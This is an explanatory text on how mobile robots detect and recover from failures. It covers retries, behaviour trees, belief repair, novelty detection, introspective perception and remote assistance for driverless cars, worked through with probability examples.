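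In summer 2019, BoxBot stood still in a laboratory for 102 days, offering trivia questions, with no recorded failure. That is more than three times the STRANDS record, but BoxBot spent only 3.7 hours of that time interacting with people. Results like this led the STRANDS team to measure activity as well as lifetime.

TritonBot returned to guiding visitors that autumn, for 44 working days. Its mean time between failures was 57 hours, almost the same as in 2018. In 14 of the 46 entries in the operator's log, the behaviour program failed because it could not communicate with a logging service. Each time, the operator restarted the affected programs. Wang attributes these failures to an update of the ROS software and deliberately left them unfixed to study a recurring problem.

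Bystanders also caused trouble. The operator blamed people for pressing the emergency button, turning the robot's head and turning down its speaker. Once, somebody stopped the robot and pushed it back to its dock but did not connect it properly, and the battery went flat. Another time, the microphone was muted for a whole day, and the robot kept greeting visitors but detected no answers. Its software could not distinguish a muted microphone from a quiet visitor, so no program restarted and no alarm went off.

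### Organising checks and fallbacks in a tree

As the number of recoveries grows, programmers need a way to keep track of them. Many use a behaviour tree, in which the end points are conditions to check and actions to take, and the branching points determine their order. A sequence runs its branches one after another and fails as soon as one fails. A fallback tries its branches in order until one succeeds. A tree for getting the delivery robot through a door might look like this:

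- Fallback: get through the door
  - Sequence: check that the map shows a gap, then drive through
  - Sequence: erase temporary obstacles from the map, then drive through
  - Sequence: reverse one metre, then drive through
  - Ask somebody for help

The program runs through the tree from the top many times a second, and each action returns a status of succeeded, failed or still running. If somebody opens the door while the robot is asking for help, the robot detects the gap on the next pass and drives through. Programmers can add or replace a branch without rewriting the others.

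Navigation2, the successor to Willow Garage's navigation software, uses a behaviour tree to coordinate planning and recovery. In *The Marathon 2* (2020), two robots running Navigation2 covered more than a marathon's distance in a university building without human assistance. They followed a 300-metre route that included a narrow doorway and a busy bridge, where students sometimes blocked their way.

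It makes sense for a robot to try quick recoveries first. Suppose that clearing the map takes 5 seconds and works 30% of the time, reversing takes 30 seconds and works 40% of the time, and asking for help takes 120 seconds and works 60% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, trying them in this order takes 5 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 120 ≈ 76 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds in the reverse order. In general, the fastest order starts with the recovery that has the highest chance of success per second.

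However, the best order depends on the cause, and a fixed tree cannot allow for a cause that nobody has included as a condition. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) list fixed order among the main limitations of ordinary behaviour trees in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*. They add that trees with many hard-coded recoveries become large and hard to manage, and that a tree may show where a task failed but not why. At a locked door, the delivery robot would go through the whole list every night unless a programmer had given it some record of previous nights.

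### When a retry repeats the mistake

Retrying works when the cause of a failure goes away by itself, for example when a person steps aside. It also works when the retry removes the cause, for example when the robot deletes an obstacle that is no longer there or a restarted program loses the bad data that made it freeze. In these cases, finding the cause first could take longer than trying again. It would also require a model of the cause, and few designers would have modelled a person who stands in a doorway to see what the robot does.

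A persistent cause makes each retry a waste of time, but the failed retries do provide evidence. Suppose that 80% of failures have a passing cause, which each retry overcomes with a probability of 0.7, and that the other 20% have a cause no retry can overcome. After n failed retries, the probability that the cause is persistent is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ).

This is 45% after one failed retry, 74% after two and 90% after three. A robot can therefore use its count of failed attempts to decide when to try something else, even without diagnosing the fault. Driving faster on carpet failed in 247 of the STRANDS robots' 263 attempts, which suggests that they needed a different remedy much sooner. Del Duchetto and colleagues give a robot stuck on a carpet as an example of a problem that a bystander could solve.

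The software that decides what the robot does next also needs the count of failed attempts. In 2018, TritonBot's charging port broke. The docking program tried five times, then reported the failure, as designed. But the higher-level program detected that the battery was still low and immediately ordered the robot to dock again. TritonBot kept driving back and forth at the dock until the student noticed. The team then programmed it to shut down if its battery was low and charging had failed. The robot can do this without any information about the charging port, as long as it records that docking failed.

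Restarts can be worthwhile even when they don't fix the underlying fault. In autumn 2019, TritonBot failed every 57 hours on average and took an average of 3.6 hours to repair, so it was available about 94% of the time. If every failure had been a logging failure that a program detected and cleared with a restart within a minute, availability would have been above 99.9%. But the robot would have stopped just as often, and its developers would have had less reason to look for the bug.

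Diagnosis is most useful when remedies are hard to carry out or the wrong one does harm. A program that traces missing messages to their source, like the one on the Graz football robots, can restart less of the system. For a robot whose map is out of date, even a perfect diagnosis would lead to the same easy step that the PR2 tried first. A reasonable compromise is to try quick, harmless recoveries first and look for the cause if they fail.

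### Learning from earlier failures

A robot that works in the same building for weeks can also learn where it tends to get stuck. The STRANDS robots recorded whether they completed each path in their network and how long it took. The software used these records to estimate each path's chance of success and travel time at different times of day, since a corridor may be clear at ten o'clock and crowded at noon. It then chose routes with a Markov decision process, favouring paths that were quick and likely to succeed.

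If a route past some desks takes 20 seconds but fails 30% of the time, and each failure adds two minutes, its average time is 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 56 seconds. A detour that takes 40 seconds and fails 2% of the time averages about 42 seconds, so the robot should take the detour. It can make this choice without knowing whether chair legs, bags or people cause the failures by the desks. But it has no detour if the only way to a room is through a difficult door.

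People can show the robot how to get through such places. In work published in 2018, Del Duchetto and colleagues had Lindsey ask for help when it failed and record the person's demonstration of how to move. From these recordings, it learned to recognise the situation and make the recovery movement itself. The researchers tested this in two situations where the robot's standard navigation typically failed, and report that it got steadily better at detecting the failures and recovering from them.

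Learning from bystanders' help makes better use of it than asking for the same push every day. Visitors freed the robot Lindsey from obstacles 706 times, and it could in principle have learned something from each rescue. A demonstration is specific to its situation, though, so the robot still has to recognise when it applies. The person demonstrating also has to know what the robot should do, and Del Duchetto and colleagues describe help with the more demanding recoveries as scarce.

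## Wrong beliefs and incomplete action models, 2005 to 2025

Restarting a program or retrying a movement doesn't help a robot that wrongly believes it has finished the job. *Belief Management for High-Level Robot Programs* (Gspandl, Pill and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an office robot that should take a letter to office C but goes to room A by mistake. Its motors, sensors and programs may all be working, but it records the letter as delivered to office C, and every later plan involving the letter starts from that false record.

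### False beliefs and faulty action models

A robot's planner relies on beliefs about the current state of the world, such as where a letter is. It also relies on an action model, which describes when the robot can take each action (its preconditions) and what the action changes (its effects).

Suppose a robot believes that a cup is on a table, but somebody has moved it to a shelf. Once the robot corrects this belief, its next plan should work. Now suppose the robot's action model allows it to grip any cup up to 30 cm away, although its arm reaches only 25 cm. The robot will keep failing to grip cups between those distances, even when it knows exactly where they are, until the action model is corrected.

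A single failure rarely shows whether the robot's belief or its action model is wrong. After one failed grasp, the robot may just need to correct its belief that it is holding the cup. If grasps keep failing at the same distance, the action model is probably wrong, but the robot needs a record of many attempts to detect this pattern.

A robot can form false beliefs through the ordinary way it keeps track of the world. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues describe the Graz group's 2024 system, in which the planning software compares an action's preconditions with its stored beliefs before the action starts. If the action later reports success, the software adds the effects listed in the action model to those beliefs. Such a robot may believe that a cup is on the table only because the model lists that as the effect of putting a cup down, even if no camera has detected it there.

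### Comparing expectations with observations

Execution monitoring means checking whether each step of a plan has had its expected effects. According to *Diagnosis of hidden faults in the RCLL* (De Bortoli, Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer, 2021), Ola Pettersson's 2005 survey of execution monitoring named missing information, unreliable resources, chance and vague concepts as the main sources of uncertainty in robots' behaviour.

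Gspandl and colleagues use two checks. The first compares each sensor reading with the value the robot's beliefs predict. The second uses invariants, which are rules that must always hold. For example, an object cannot be in two rooms at once, and if a pressure sensor detects a weight, the robot must be carrying something. Invariants can expose errors in beliefs that the robot cannot check directly.

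A mismatch may come from a mistake several actions earlier. If the robot looks for the letter in office C and doesn't find it, deleting the belief that the letter is there wouldn't tell it whether it had dropped the letter off elsewhere or never picked it up.

### Rewriting the robot's history

Gspandl and colleagues added this kind of reasoning to IndiGolog, a robot programming language based on logic. In this logic, the state of the world follows from the initial state and the list of actions since then. A robot can therefore correct its beliefs by finding a different list of actions that fits what it has observed.

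The method builds on Gero Iwan's history-based diagnosis, which looks for a sequence of events rather than a broken component, as model-based diagnosis of parts would. The program can either replace an action with a faulty variant, such as picking up the wrong object, or insert an exogenous event, a change that the robot did not cause, such as a person taking the letter. Gspandl and colleagues also allow for wrong sensor readings.

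Suppose the robot believes it has picked up a letter, gone to room 1 and put the letter down, but then cannot detect it. The robot may have failed to pick it up, somebody may have taken it on the way, or the latest sensor reading may be wrong. Each explanation gives a revised history of what happened. That history must contain only changes that the model allows, each action in it must have been possible at that point, and the result must agree with the sensor readings and the invariants.

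Every change has a cost, and the program prefers the history with the lowest total:

cost of a history = sum of the costs of its changes.

A designer could give each change a penalty of −ln p, where p is its probability. If the changes are independent, adding their penalties corresponds to multiplying their probabilities, so the history with the lowest total penalty is roughly the most probable one. The robot acts on that history but keeps a limited pool of others in case later readings contradict it, much as Livingstone 2 did on the satellite EO-1.

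The program cannot examine every possible history. Suppose the robot has taken l actions, each with m faulty variants, and up to k exogenous events of n different kinds could have followed each action. The number of candidate histories is then

[(m + 1)(1 + n + n² + … + nᵏ)]ˡ.

With 40 actions, two variants of each, one kind of exogenous event and at most two such events after each action, there are 9⁴⁰, or about 10³⁸, candidates. But if at most two things went wrong in the whole history, a second formula in the paper gives only 7,260. The search is manageable as long as faults are few or the robot notices them soon.

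### The missing cup

Suppose a robot picks up a cup from a kitchen counter, carries it to a table and puts it down. It then looks at the table and sees no cup. Its model contains three explanations. A grasp silently fails in 5% of deliveries, the robot misreads an image in 2%, and a person removes the cup in 1%. If only one of these has happened, dividing each weight by the total of 8% gives the following shares:

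| Explanation | Weight | Share | Second look at the table | Look at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grasp silently failed | 5% | 62.5% | No cup | Cup |
| The robot misread the image | 2% | 25% | Cup | No cup |
| A person removed the cup | 1% | 12.5% | No cup | No cup |

The most probable explanation is less than two thirds likely, so the robot should check before acting on it. If it assumed a failed grasp and fetched another cup, there would be a one in four chance of two cups on the table.

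The last two columns show what the robot would see in each case, assuming the new images are reliable. The pair of results is different for each explanation, so the robot can tell which one is right by looking in both places. If it sees no cup in either place, a person must have taken it.

The robot starts with 1.30 bits of uncertainty, by the entropy measure that the General Diagnostic Engine used. Looking at the counter would leave 0.34 bits on average, while a second look at the table would leave 0.49. Looking at the counter is therefore more informative, but the robot is already at the table. If a second look takes 5 seconds and a trip to the counter takes 60, checking the table first takes 50 seconds on average, compared with about 84 seconds for checking the counter first, including any trip back to the table.

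The robot should take its second look from a different position. If it missed a white cup on a white tablecloth, another image from the same place would probably lead to the same mistake, and the robot would wrongly treat that image as independent evidence.

*Using Platform Models for a Guided Explanatory Diagnosis Generation for Mobile Robots* describes a program that chooses such checks automatically. It assigns probabilities to hardware faults and selects the sensing action with the highest expected information gain. The program assumes that sensing actions always return correct results, so it would have trouble with the white tablecloth.

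### Results in simulation

Gspandl and colleagues tested belief repair on a simulated robot that had to deliver three objects in a 59-room building. Without faults, a mission took about 40 actions. The robot attempted each of 50 missions ten times under every combination of faults and sensing rates, both with belief repair and with an ordinary program.

In the simplest condition, the robot picked up nothing in 40% of attempts and the wrong object in 20%. The researchers then added a 30% chance of failing to release an object, a 5% chance of a sensing error, and finally a 20% chance that somebody would snatch the object. The table shows the share of missions completed.

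| Faults | Ordinary program, sensing after every action | Belief repair, sensing after every action | Ordinary program, sensing after every third action | Belief repair, sensing after every third action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup errors | 100% | 100% | 31% | 99% |
| Also failed releases | 51% | 100% | 20% | 99% |
| Also sensing errors | 18% | 96% | 17% | 71% |
| Also snatched objects | 6% | 77% | 3% | 52% |

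The ordinary program did not need belief repair when pickup errors were the only faults and sensing was frequent, presumably because it could detect each failed pickup at once. Belief repair helped most when a fault could go unnoticed for several actions or when the sensors could be wrong.

Belief repair helped, but it took more computing time. The ordinary program averaged about 29 seconds in every condition. With belief repair, the average was 38 to 87 seconds in the first three fault conditions and 644 to 845 seconds in the fourth, in which people could snatch objects.

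The simulation also produced only the kinds of fault that the robot's model contained. The results are good evidence that the search can find the right explanation when the model includes it, but they don't show how often a model written for a real office would include it.

De Bortoli and colleagues applied the same idea to their own robots, which compete in the RoboCup Logistics League (RCLL) by carrying parts between machines to assemble products. A robot sometimes dropped a part on the floor while trying to put it into a machine, but reported success because it had no sensor to detect the drop. The error became apparent only when a robot came to collect the product and found nothing there. Without diagnosis, the robot typically stayed at the machine and kept trying to collect it.

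After such a failure, the new program goes back through only the earlier steps that involved the same machine, which greatly reduces the search. If it infers that a robot dropped the part, it corrects the history and replays it from the initial state. The planner then has accurate beliefs and can plan to build the product again.

In simulation, each version of the software played ten games twice, with three orders per game. The version with diagnosis delivered 42 of the 60 possible products, and the version without it 32. The version with diagnosis delivered more products in seven games and fewer in two. This is encouraging, but with only ten games, the difference could be due to chance. De Bortoli and colleagues add that the dropped parts still affected performance and that the robots' lower-level software also needed improvement.

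### Combining evidence from different layers

When a robot drops a part, the program that controls the arm cannot detect the drop. The planner can infer it later, because its model specifies that the machine's next step requires the part.

Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues built their 2024 system around this difference. The lowest of its three layers carries out skills such as driving to a place, using precise values such as the robot's position. The middle layer uses behaviour trees to combine skills into tasks. The top layer plans sequences of tasks using simpler facts, such as which machine holds a part. Higher layers have less detail but cover a longer period. A layer does not simply accept a report of success from the one below.

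A report of failure can be misleading too. To go through a closed door, a robot may have to check the door, open it, drive through and close it. If only the last step fails, the task has failed, but the robot is now on the other side of the door. A planner that ignored all the effects of the failed task would believe the robot was still in the first room. Before the top layer updates its beliefs, the middle layer therefore has to determine which effects occurred.

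This is harder with a real behaviour tree, which can contain retries and alternative branches. For now, Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues treat each tree as a fixed sequence of steps. They report that the system worked in the RoboCup Logistics League, where it always gave the robots a way to recover, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that the layers are poorly integrated, which leaves the robots uncertain about the true situation. The robots therefore recover in drastic ways that may lose a good position unnecessarily.

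### Planning with assumptions about unseen objects

Some tasks require a robot to make plans involving things it has never seen. Many planners make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not in the model as false or impossible. If a robot has just arrived in a building and has no magazine on its map, such a planner cannot plan to find one.

Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues (2017), in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, solved this by letting the planner make explicit assumptions. Their robot, Dora, has a map of what it has seen and a store of general knowledge, such as which objects are common in which rooms. To find a magazine, it might assume that an unexplored area leads to a meeting room, with a probability of 0.3, and that the meeting room contains a magazine, with a probability of 0.8. The plan to go there and search then has a 24% chance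 of success (0.3 × 0.8).

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest value of

total cost of actions + (1 − P) × R,

where P is the probability that all the assumptions are true and R is the reward for reaching the goal. The second term penalises plans that depend on unlikely assumptions. In the example, moving and searching cost 207. If R is 1,000 (an invented value), the total is 207 + 0.76 × 1,000 = 967. Searching a nearby office for a cost of 205, with a 5% chance of finding a magazine there, would come to 1,155, so the robot explores instead. It makes a new plan whenever it discovers that an assumption was wrong.

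If the robot runs out of promising plans, it tries to explain the failure by searching for a set of assumptions under which the same actions would have led to what it observed. This search uses more detailed action models that include ways to fail, such as a closed door or a person in the way. These models would slow down ordinary planning, so the robot uses them only after a failure.

Hanheide and colleagues require an explanation of a failure to assign a definite value to every unknown fact on which the results of the robot's actions depended, such as the magazine's location. Without this requirement, the planner could account for not finding the magazine simply by dropping its assumption that the magazine was in the room, which would remove the contradiction but give no reason for the failure.

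Dora was tested in part of an office building with two offices, a meeting room and a corridor. It succeeded in all seven attempts to explore the area and all six attempts to identify the types of room. It found the magazine in only 11 of 21 attempts, taking about 22 minutes on average when it succeeded. Of the ten failures, two occurred because the battery ran out, five because the robot spent more than five minutes planning, and three because of faulty perception.

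The headline figure overstates how reliable the explanations were. Hanheide and colleagues tested them on the three perception failures and on seven further runs in which they had hidden the magazine on a shelf in the meeting room. They report explanations for nine of the ten runs in the text, but their results table lists only eight. In one of the other two runs, the robot mistook something else for the magazine and believed it had succeeded, so it produced no explanation. In the other, the planner ran out of memory.

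The robot's explanations could also be wrong. Of the seven runs with a hidden magazine, only two produced a top-ranked explanation in which something in the meeting room was concealing it. In one of these, the researchers had shut the robot in the meeting room and told it where it was. In two other runs, the robot concluded that the magazine did not exist.

Dora can check some explanations by asking a person. In one of two trials, it found somebody and asked whether the meeting room had a container, whether the magazine was in it, and whether magazines and containers were usually found in such places. The person answered yes each time, so the robot could update both its map and its general knowledge. In the other trial, it stopped after two questions. Asking is a sensible way to find out where one magazine is, but one person's answer is weak evidence for a general rule.

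### Learning from failed actions

In *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots*, Jazzaa, McCluskey and Peebles (2025) had a real robot use its own failures to correct a wrong precondition in its action model, which none of the above does. The robot, a small humanoid called NAO, had to walk to a table and grip a cup. It could reach the cup from 15 to 23 cm away, but the researchers set the upper limit in its model to 27 cm, so the planner sometimes placed the robot too far away.

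The robot keeps a record of the conditions in which each action succeeded. After a failure, it works as follows:

1. It looks for values that have never occurred in a successful attempt, such as a distance of 26 cm.
2. It moves the suspicious value a small step towards the nearest successful one. If the nearest success was at 22 cm and the step is 1 cm, the new limit is 25 cm.
3. It uses the new limit provisionally and tries again. Further failures lower the limit, and a success at the new value confirms it.
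4. If the new value already appears among the successes, it rejects the change, because something else probably caused the failure.

For each type of error, the researchers generated 100 problems, let the robot correct its model as it worked through them, and then had it solve them again. The number of failures fell, and the robot corrected the maximum distance to 23 cm. It was right 94% of the time when it identified the distance limit as a cause of failure, but only 44% of the time when it identified the angle of the cup.

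Inaccurate sensors made learning harder. The NAO's camera measured distance poorly, so a reading of 23 cm appeared in both successful and failed attempts. The robot stops treating a value as suspicious once it has been recorded in a successful attempt.

Because the method learns only from failures, it also cannot correct a limit that is too strict. If the model allowed gripping only up to 18 cm, the planner would never try 20 cm, so no action would fail and the robot would never learn that it could reach further.

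Jazzaa and colleagues introduce their method with a more ambitious example that they did not test, in which a robot fails to unscrew a greasy bolt and learns that the bolt head must be clean. The closest experiment involved a missing relationship between distance and angle, because the robot could grip a cup over a wider range of angles at 15 cm than at 20 cm. The robot's judgements were 64% accurate, but the researchers had already recorded that relationship in its database. To learn about grease, the robot would first need a measurement of how clean the bolt was.

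### Explanations the robot cannot express

If the missing cup had rolled off the table and under a sofa, the robot would look at the table again, then at the counter, and find nothing in either place. It would conclude that a person had taken the cup, because its model has no other explanation that fits. The calculation would be correct, and checking the same two places again would only strengthen the false conclusion.

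Gspandl and colleagues point out that their method needs a model of every potential fault, and leave open whether a robot could cope with unmodelled faults. The 2024 Graz system has the same requirement. Jazzaa and colleagues' robot can consider only the quantities it records.

Hanheide and colleagues' robot can hypothesise new objects and rooms, but only of types it already knows. If a fact changes and none of the robot's actions could have affected it, the cause lies outside the robot's model, and the program leaves the change out of its explanation. The program can then explain the rest of what happened, but the omitted change may have caused the failure. Hanheide and colleagues add that many robot failures involve violations of "tacit design assumptions", which designers are unlikely to write down because they are unaware of making them.

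Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues suggest using large language models as a source of common sense, and having robots ask for advice when a situation is unclear. Either source could provide the suggestion that a missing cup had rolled under the sofa, but the robot could use this in its plans only if its planning model could represent one object being under another.

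## Noticing situations the model does not cover, 2004 to 2026

On the bend, both of the delivery robot's encoders read 0.5 m/s, while the laser measured a forward speed of 0.4 m/s and a turning rate of 0.4 radians per second. The program assigned a 98% probability to a faulty left encoder, and this diagnosis looked convincing.

But suppose the floor was wet. The left wheel did turn at 0.5 m/s, but it slipped and moved its side of the robot forward at only 0.3 m/s, while the right wheel gripped. The robot's speed was then (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4 m/s and its turning rate was (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4 radians per second. These are the same readings that led the program to diagnose an encoder fault, but here all four sensors were working correctly.

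The model includes sensor faults but not floor conditions, so the 98% only measures how likely the left encoder is to be at fault compared with the other sensors. A technician who trusted that figure would replace a working encoder, and the robot would slip again on the next wet patch.

### How the robot could find out about the floor

A designer could add slipping to the list of explanations. If a wheel slips on 5% of bends in this building and an encoder has a 1% chance of being faulty, slipping is five times as likely as a broken left encoder, or about 83% to 17%. More readings from the same bend would not help tell the two apart, because both would produce the same values.

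A second encoder on the left wheel could distinguish wheel slip from an encoder fault. It would read 0.5 m/s if the wheel is slipping and 0.3 m/s if the first encoder is wrong. Another laser would only confirm how the robot is moving, which is not in doubt.

The robot could also repeat the bend on dry carpet. The likely cause is the floor if the readings agree there, and the encoder if they still disagree. This test can mislead, since a loose cable may make contact on the carpet, and a wet tyre may keep slipping for a few metres. But the robot can do it without any concept of slipping. Learning that the trouble occurs in one place would be enough for it to slow down there or take another route.

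### When no listed explanation fits

A robot that lacks the right explanation can sometimes still discover that all its explanations are wrong, provided each one makes predictions that can fail. Suppose its model covers exactly two encoder faults, a dead encoder that reads zero and one that misses every second pulse and so reads half the true speed. If the laser and gyroscope are right, the left side of the robot is moving at 0.3 m/s, so the left encoder should read 0.3 if it is healthy, 0.15 if it is missing pulses and 0 if it is dead. If it reads 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, even the closest prediction is 20 standard deviations off, so the true cause is almost certainly not among the three.

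The program has to check for this separately, because the shares of the listed explanations always add up to 100%, as in the particle filters that Verma and colleagues described in 2004. The useful quantity is the probability of the readings z under the whole list of explanations h:

p(z) = Σ p(z | h) P(h).

Bayes' rule divides by this sum, p(z), to calculate each explanation's share, so the shares don't show how large the sum is. If p(z) falls far below its usual level, the robot has met something its model does not cover, even if one explanation has a share of 99%.

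A flexible model hides this signal. Reiter's theory lets a broken encoder report anything, so some explanation always fits, even when the floor caused the readings. Sherlock's "unknown" mode is a compromise if the robot interprets it cautiously. When the left encoder's unknown mode gets the largest share, the robot should report that it cannot explain the left wheel's readings, not that the encoder is broken.

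### Novelty detection in planning robots

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work on this problem through its SAIL-ON programme. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. A wet floor would probably count as a new interaction between wheel and ground.

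*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes a simple novelty detector. The agent first learns rules that predict what each action will change, then stops learning and performs its task. It raises an alarm if the same rule makes a wrong prediction twice in a row, or if predictions from the same state keep failing on successive visits. After an alarm, it starts learning again.

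A real robot that checks once a second would raise fewer false alarms if it waited for three failures in a row, but it could then cross a wet patch in two seconds without raising an alarm.

A robot can also notice a gap in its model only when it gets stuck. In *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a method that Scheutz helped to develop, an agent follows a symbolic plan until something new blocks it, then uses reinforcement learning to find a way past. The paper argues that revising the preconditions and effects of known actions is not enough, because this can express only what follows from the agent's existing knowledge. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) also combines planning with learning, for cases where a particular object prevents a skill from having its expected effect.

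An impasse is easy to detect, but it comes late, and a robot with a slipping wheel may complete its delivery without ever reaching one. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* acknowledges that it assumes a relatively simple form of novelty detection, and notes that related methods often work in environments where all actions are discrete. In such environments an action either has its predicted effect or does not, whereas a wheel can slip by any amount.

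Detecting a novelty is also much easier than working out what it is. *AI Autonomy* (2022) points out that an agent needs rich knowledge of the world to characterise something new. Thierauf and Scheutz observe that a robot's model may have no way to represent a novel failure state, in which case the planner cannot reason about it.

### Perception that predicts its own errors

The wheel formula fails on wet floors, and a robot could learn to predict this from the floor's appearance without learning why it happens. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for cameras. *Introspective Perception* (2016) proposed training a program to predict a vision system's failures directly from raw sensor data. Early versions needed people to supply examples of failures before the robot started work.

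Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, let the robot collect the examples itself. One of their programs estimates distances from a pair of ordinary cameras:

1. The robot drives around with a depth camera as well, and compares the two sets of distances.
2. It labels the parts of each image where the ordinary cameras were wrong.
3. A neural network learns to predict these errors from the ordinary images alone.
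4. The robot can then use the predictions in places where the depth camera does not work or is absent.

The network learned to associate reflections in puddles with false obstacle detections by the cameras. A second version, for a program that tracks the robot's position from images, learned to identify the robot's own shadow, glare, shiny surfaces and pedestrians as sources of error without being given a list of them.

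Rabiee and Biswas tested the position tracker on recordings from a wheeled robot that had driven more than 7 km around a university campus in a week. Ignoring or giving less weight to the unreliable parts of each image increased the average distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres and reduced the error in measured movement from 9.2% to 5.9%. Doing this made almost no difference on KITTI, an easier public set of driving recordings.

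This is an improvement, but at this lower failure rate a robot driving 1 km a day would still lose track of its position about 48 times a month. The test conditions were deliberately difficult, so the robot might fail less often in an ordinary building. The method also did worse than the original tracker on some fast turns in simulation, because it rejected unreliable features near the robot and could not find enough others to replace them.

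The robot can learn only about errors that its second source of information reveals. If the ordinary cameras and the depth camera make the same error at a glass door, their distances agree and the network learns to treat them as reliable. The delivery robot could use its laser as the second source, saving a picture of the floor whenever the wheels and the laser disagree. After enough wet patches, it might learn that its wheel measurements are less reliable on shiny tiles. A later disagreement on dry carpet would then be stronger evidence of an encoder fault.

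### Learning the limits of competence

A prediction of failure is useful only if the robot plans with it. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) defines a competence-aware system, which plans both what to do and how independently to do it. Each option pairs an action with a level of autonomy, such as crossing a lobby alone or asking for approval first. The system combines a model of the task, a model of which levels it may use, and a model of how people respond. It looks for the most efficient plan that uses only the levels its rules allow in each situation.

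Suppose crossing the lobby takes 20 seconds, getting stuck adds 300 seconds and asking somebody to check the floor adds 30. On a wet floor, the robot gets stuck 15% of the time if it crosses without asking and 2% of the time after a check. Crossing without asking then takes 20 + 0.15 × 300 = 65 seconds on average, and asking first takes 20 + 30 + 0.02 × 300 = 56. On a dry floor, where the robot gets stuck 1% of the time, crossing without asking takes only 23 seconds on average. The robot should therefore ask only when the floor is wet.

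But the robot can learn this rule only if it can tell the two floors apart. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) points out that Basich's earlier method needs a hand-picked list of features that might be related to failure. A robot without "wet" on its list would average its experience on wet and dry floors and might ask at the wrong times. Methods that record failures by location, as the STRANDS robots did, need many attempts at each place and cannot transfer what they learn to a new building.

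Rabiee and colleagues therefore used the self-assessing cameras to find the relevant features. Designers still have to list the classes of failure, such as collisions, but not their causes. This is much more manageable, since a blank wall, a small object or a misjudged surface can each cause a collision, and the consequences may be the same.

The robot keeps an estimate of the chance of failure on each stretch of its map and updates it on every pass:

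l_t = ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)) + l_(t−1) − l_0,

where p_t is the probability of failure suggested by the latest images, l_t is the updated estimate expressed as log odds, and l_0 is its starting value. If the robot starts at 1% and its images suggest 20% on three successive passes, the estimate rises to 20%, then 86%, then 99%. It can avoid a bad route before getting stuck there even once. The rise is so steep because the formula treats each pass as independent evidence, although three pictures of the same harmless reflection may all contain the same mistake.

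Rabiee and colleagues report that their method reduced navigation failures by more than 80% compared with competence-aware planners without introspective perception. They made this comparison in simulation and also tried their method on a real robot.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a robot checks for unfamiliar situations once a second during a 12-hour day, and 0.1% of checks on ordinary situations give a false alarm. That is 43,200 checks and about 43 false alarms. If one unfamiliar event really occurs each day and the robot catches it 90% of the time, the share of alarms that are real is

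0.9 / (0.9 + 43.2) ≈ 2%.

If the event occurs once a month, the share falls to about 0.07%, or one alarm in 1,400. Unfamiliar events tend to be rare, so this problem affects their detectors more than most. If the robot stopped for five minutes after each alarm, it would lose 3.6 hours of its 12-hour day.

If the robot still caught 90% of real events, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 68% in the daily case. A published accuracy figure is therefore little use without the number of checks per day and the frequency of real events. For example, the failure-prediction scores that Rabiee and Biswas give for individual pixels are not enough to work out how often a robot would stop for no reason.

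The robot can do better by checking again before it does anything that takes much time or effort. Suppose a ten-second closer look confirms 90% of real events and dismisses 95% of false alarms. About two false alarms a day would remain, and 27% of the alarms left would be real. The closer looks would take about seven minutes a day. As with the missing cup, the second look should use a different viewpoint or sensor.

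### Stopping, looking and asking

The right response also depends on the kind of disturbance. Thierauf and Scheutz describe an earlier taxonomy that sorts disturbances by whether they are temporary, have any impact, and can be predicted, detected, avoided or mitigated. If an underwater robot temporarily loses contact with its ship, it can wait, or keep moving until it leaves the area that blocks the signal. A drone that can predict a thunderstorm can plan a route around it.

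After an alarm about something unknown, the robot may be unable to answer these questions, but it can still slow down, look again or return to a place where everything worked. A programmer can write these responses in advance because they do not depend on what caused the alarm.

Stopping is the most common general response, but it is safe only in some places. A delivery robot can usually wait without harm in a wide corridor, but not in front of a fire exit. A car can't safely stop in the middle of a junction.

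If stopping and looking again do not help, the robot can ask a person, as driverless taxis do on a large scale. When a Waymo car is unsure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who answers but does not drive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help.

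An assistant can also give the wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted the assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

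The car had noticed the right problem, and Waymo's cars can reject advice. A car could treat an answer as evidence and weigh it against what its own sensors detect. Suppose it is 95% sure that the signals are active, and assistants are wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%.

That is far too high to justify driving past children, especially when the car could ask again at the cost of a short wait.

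### When a whole fleet asks at once

One assistant can serve 43 cars only if they need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars already treated a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

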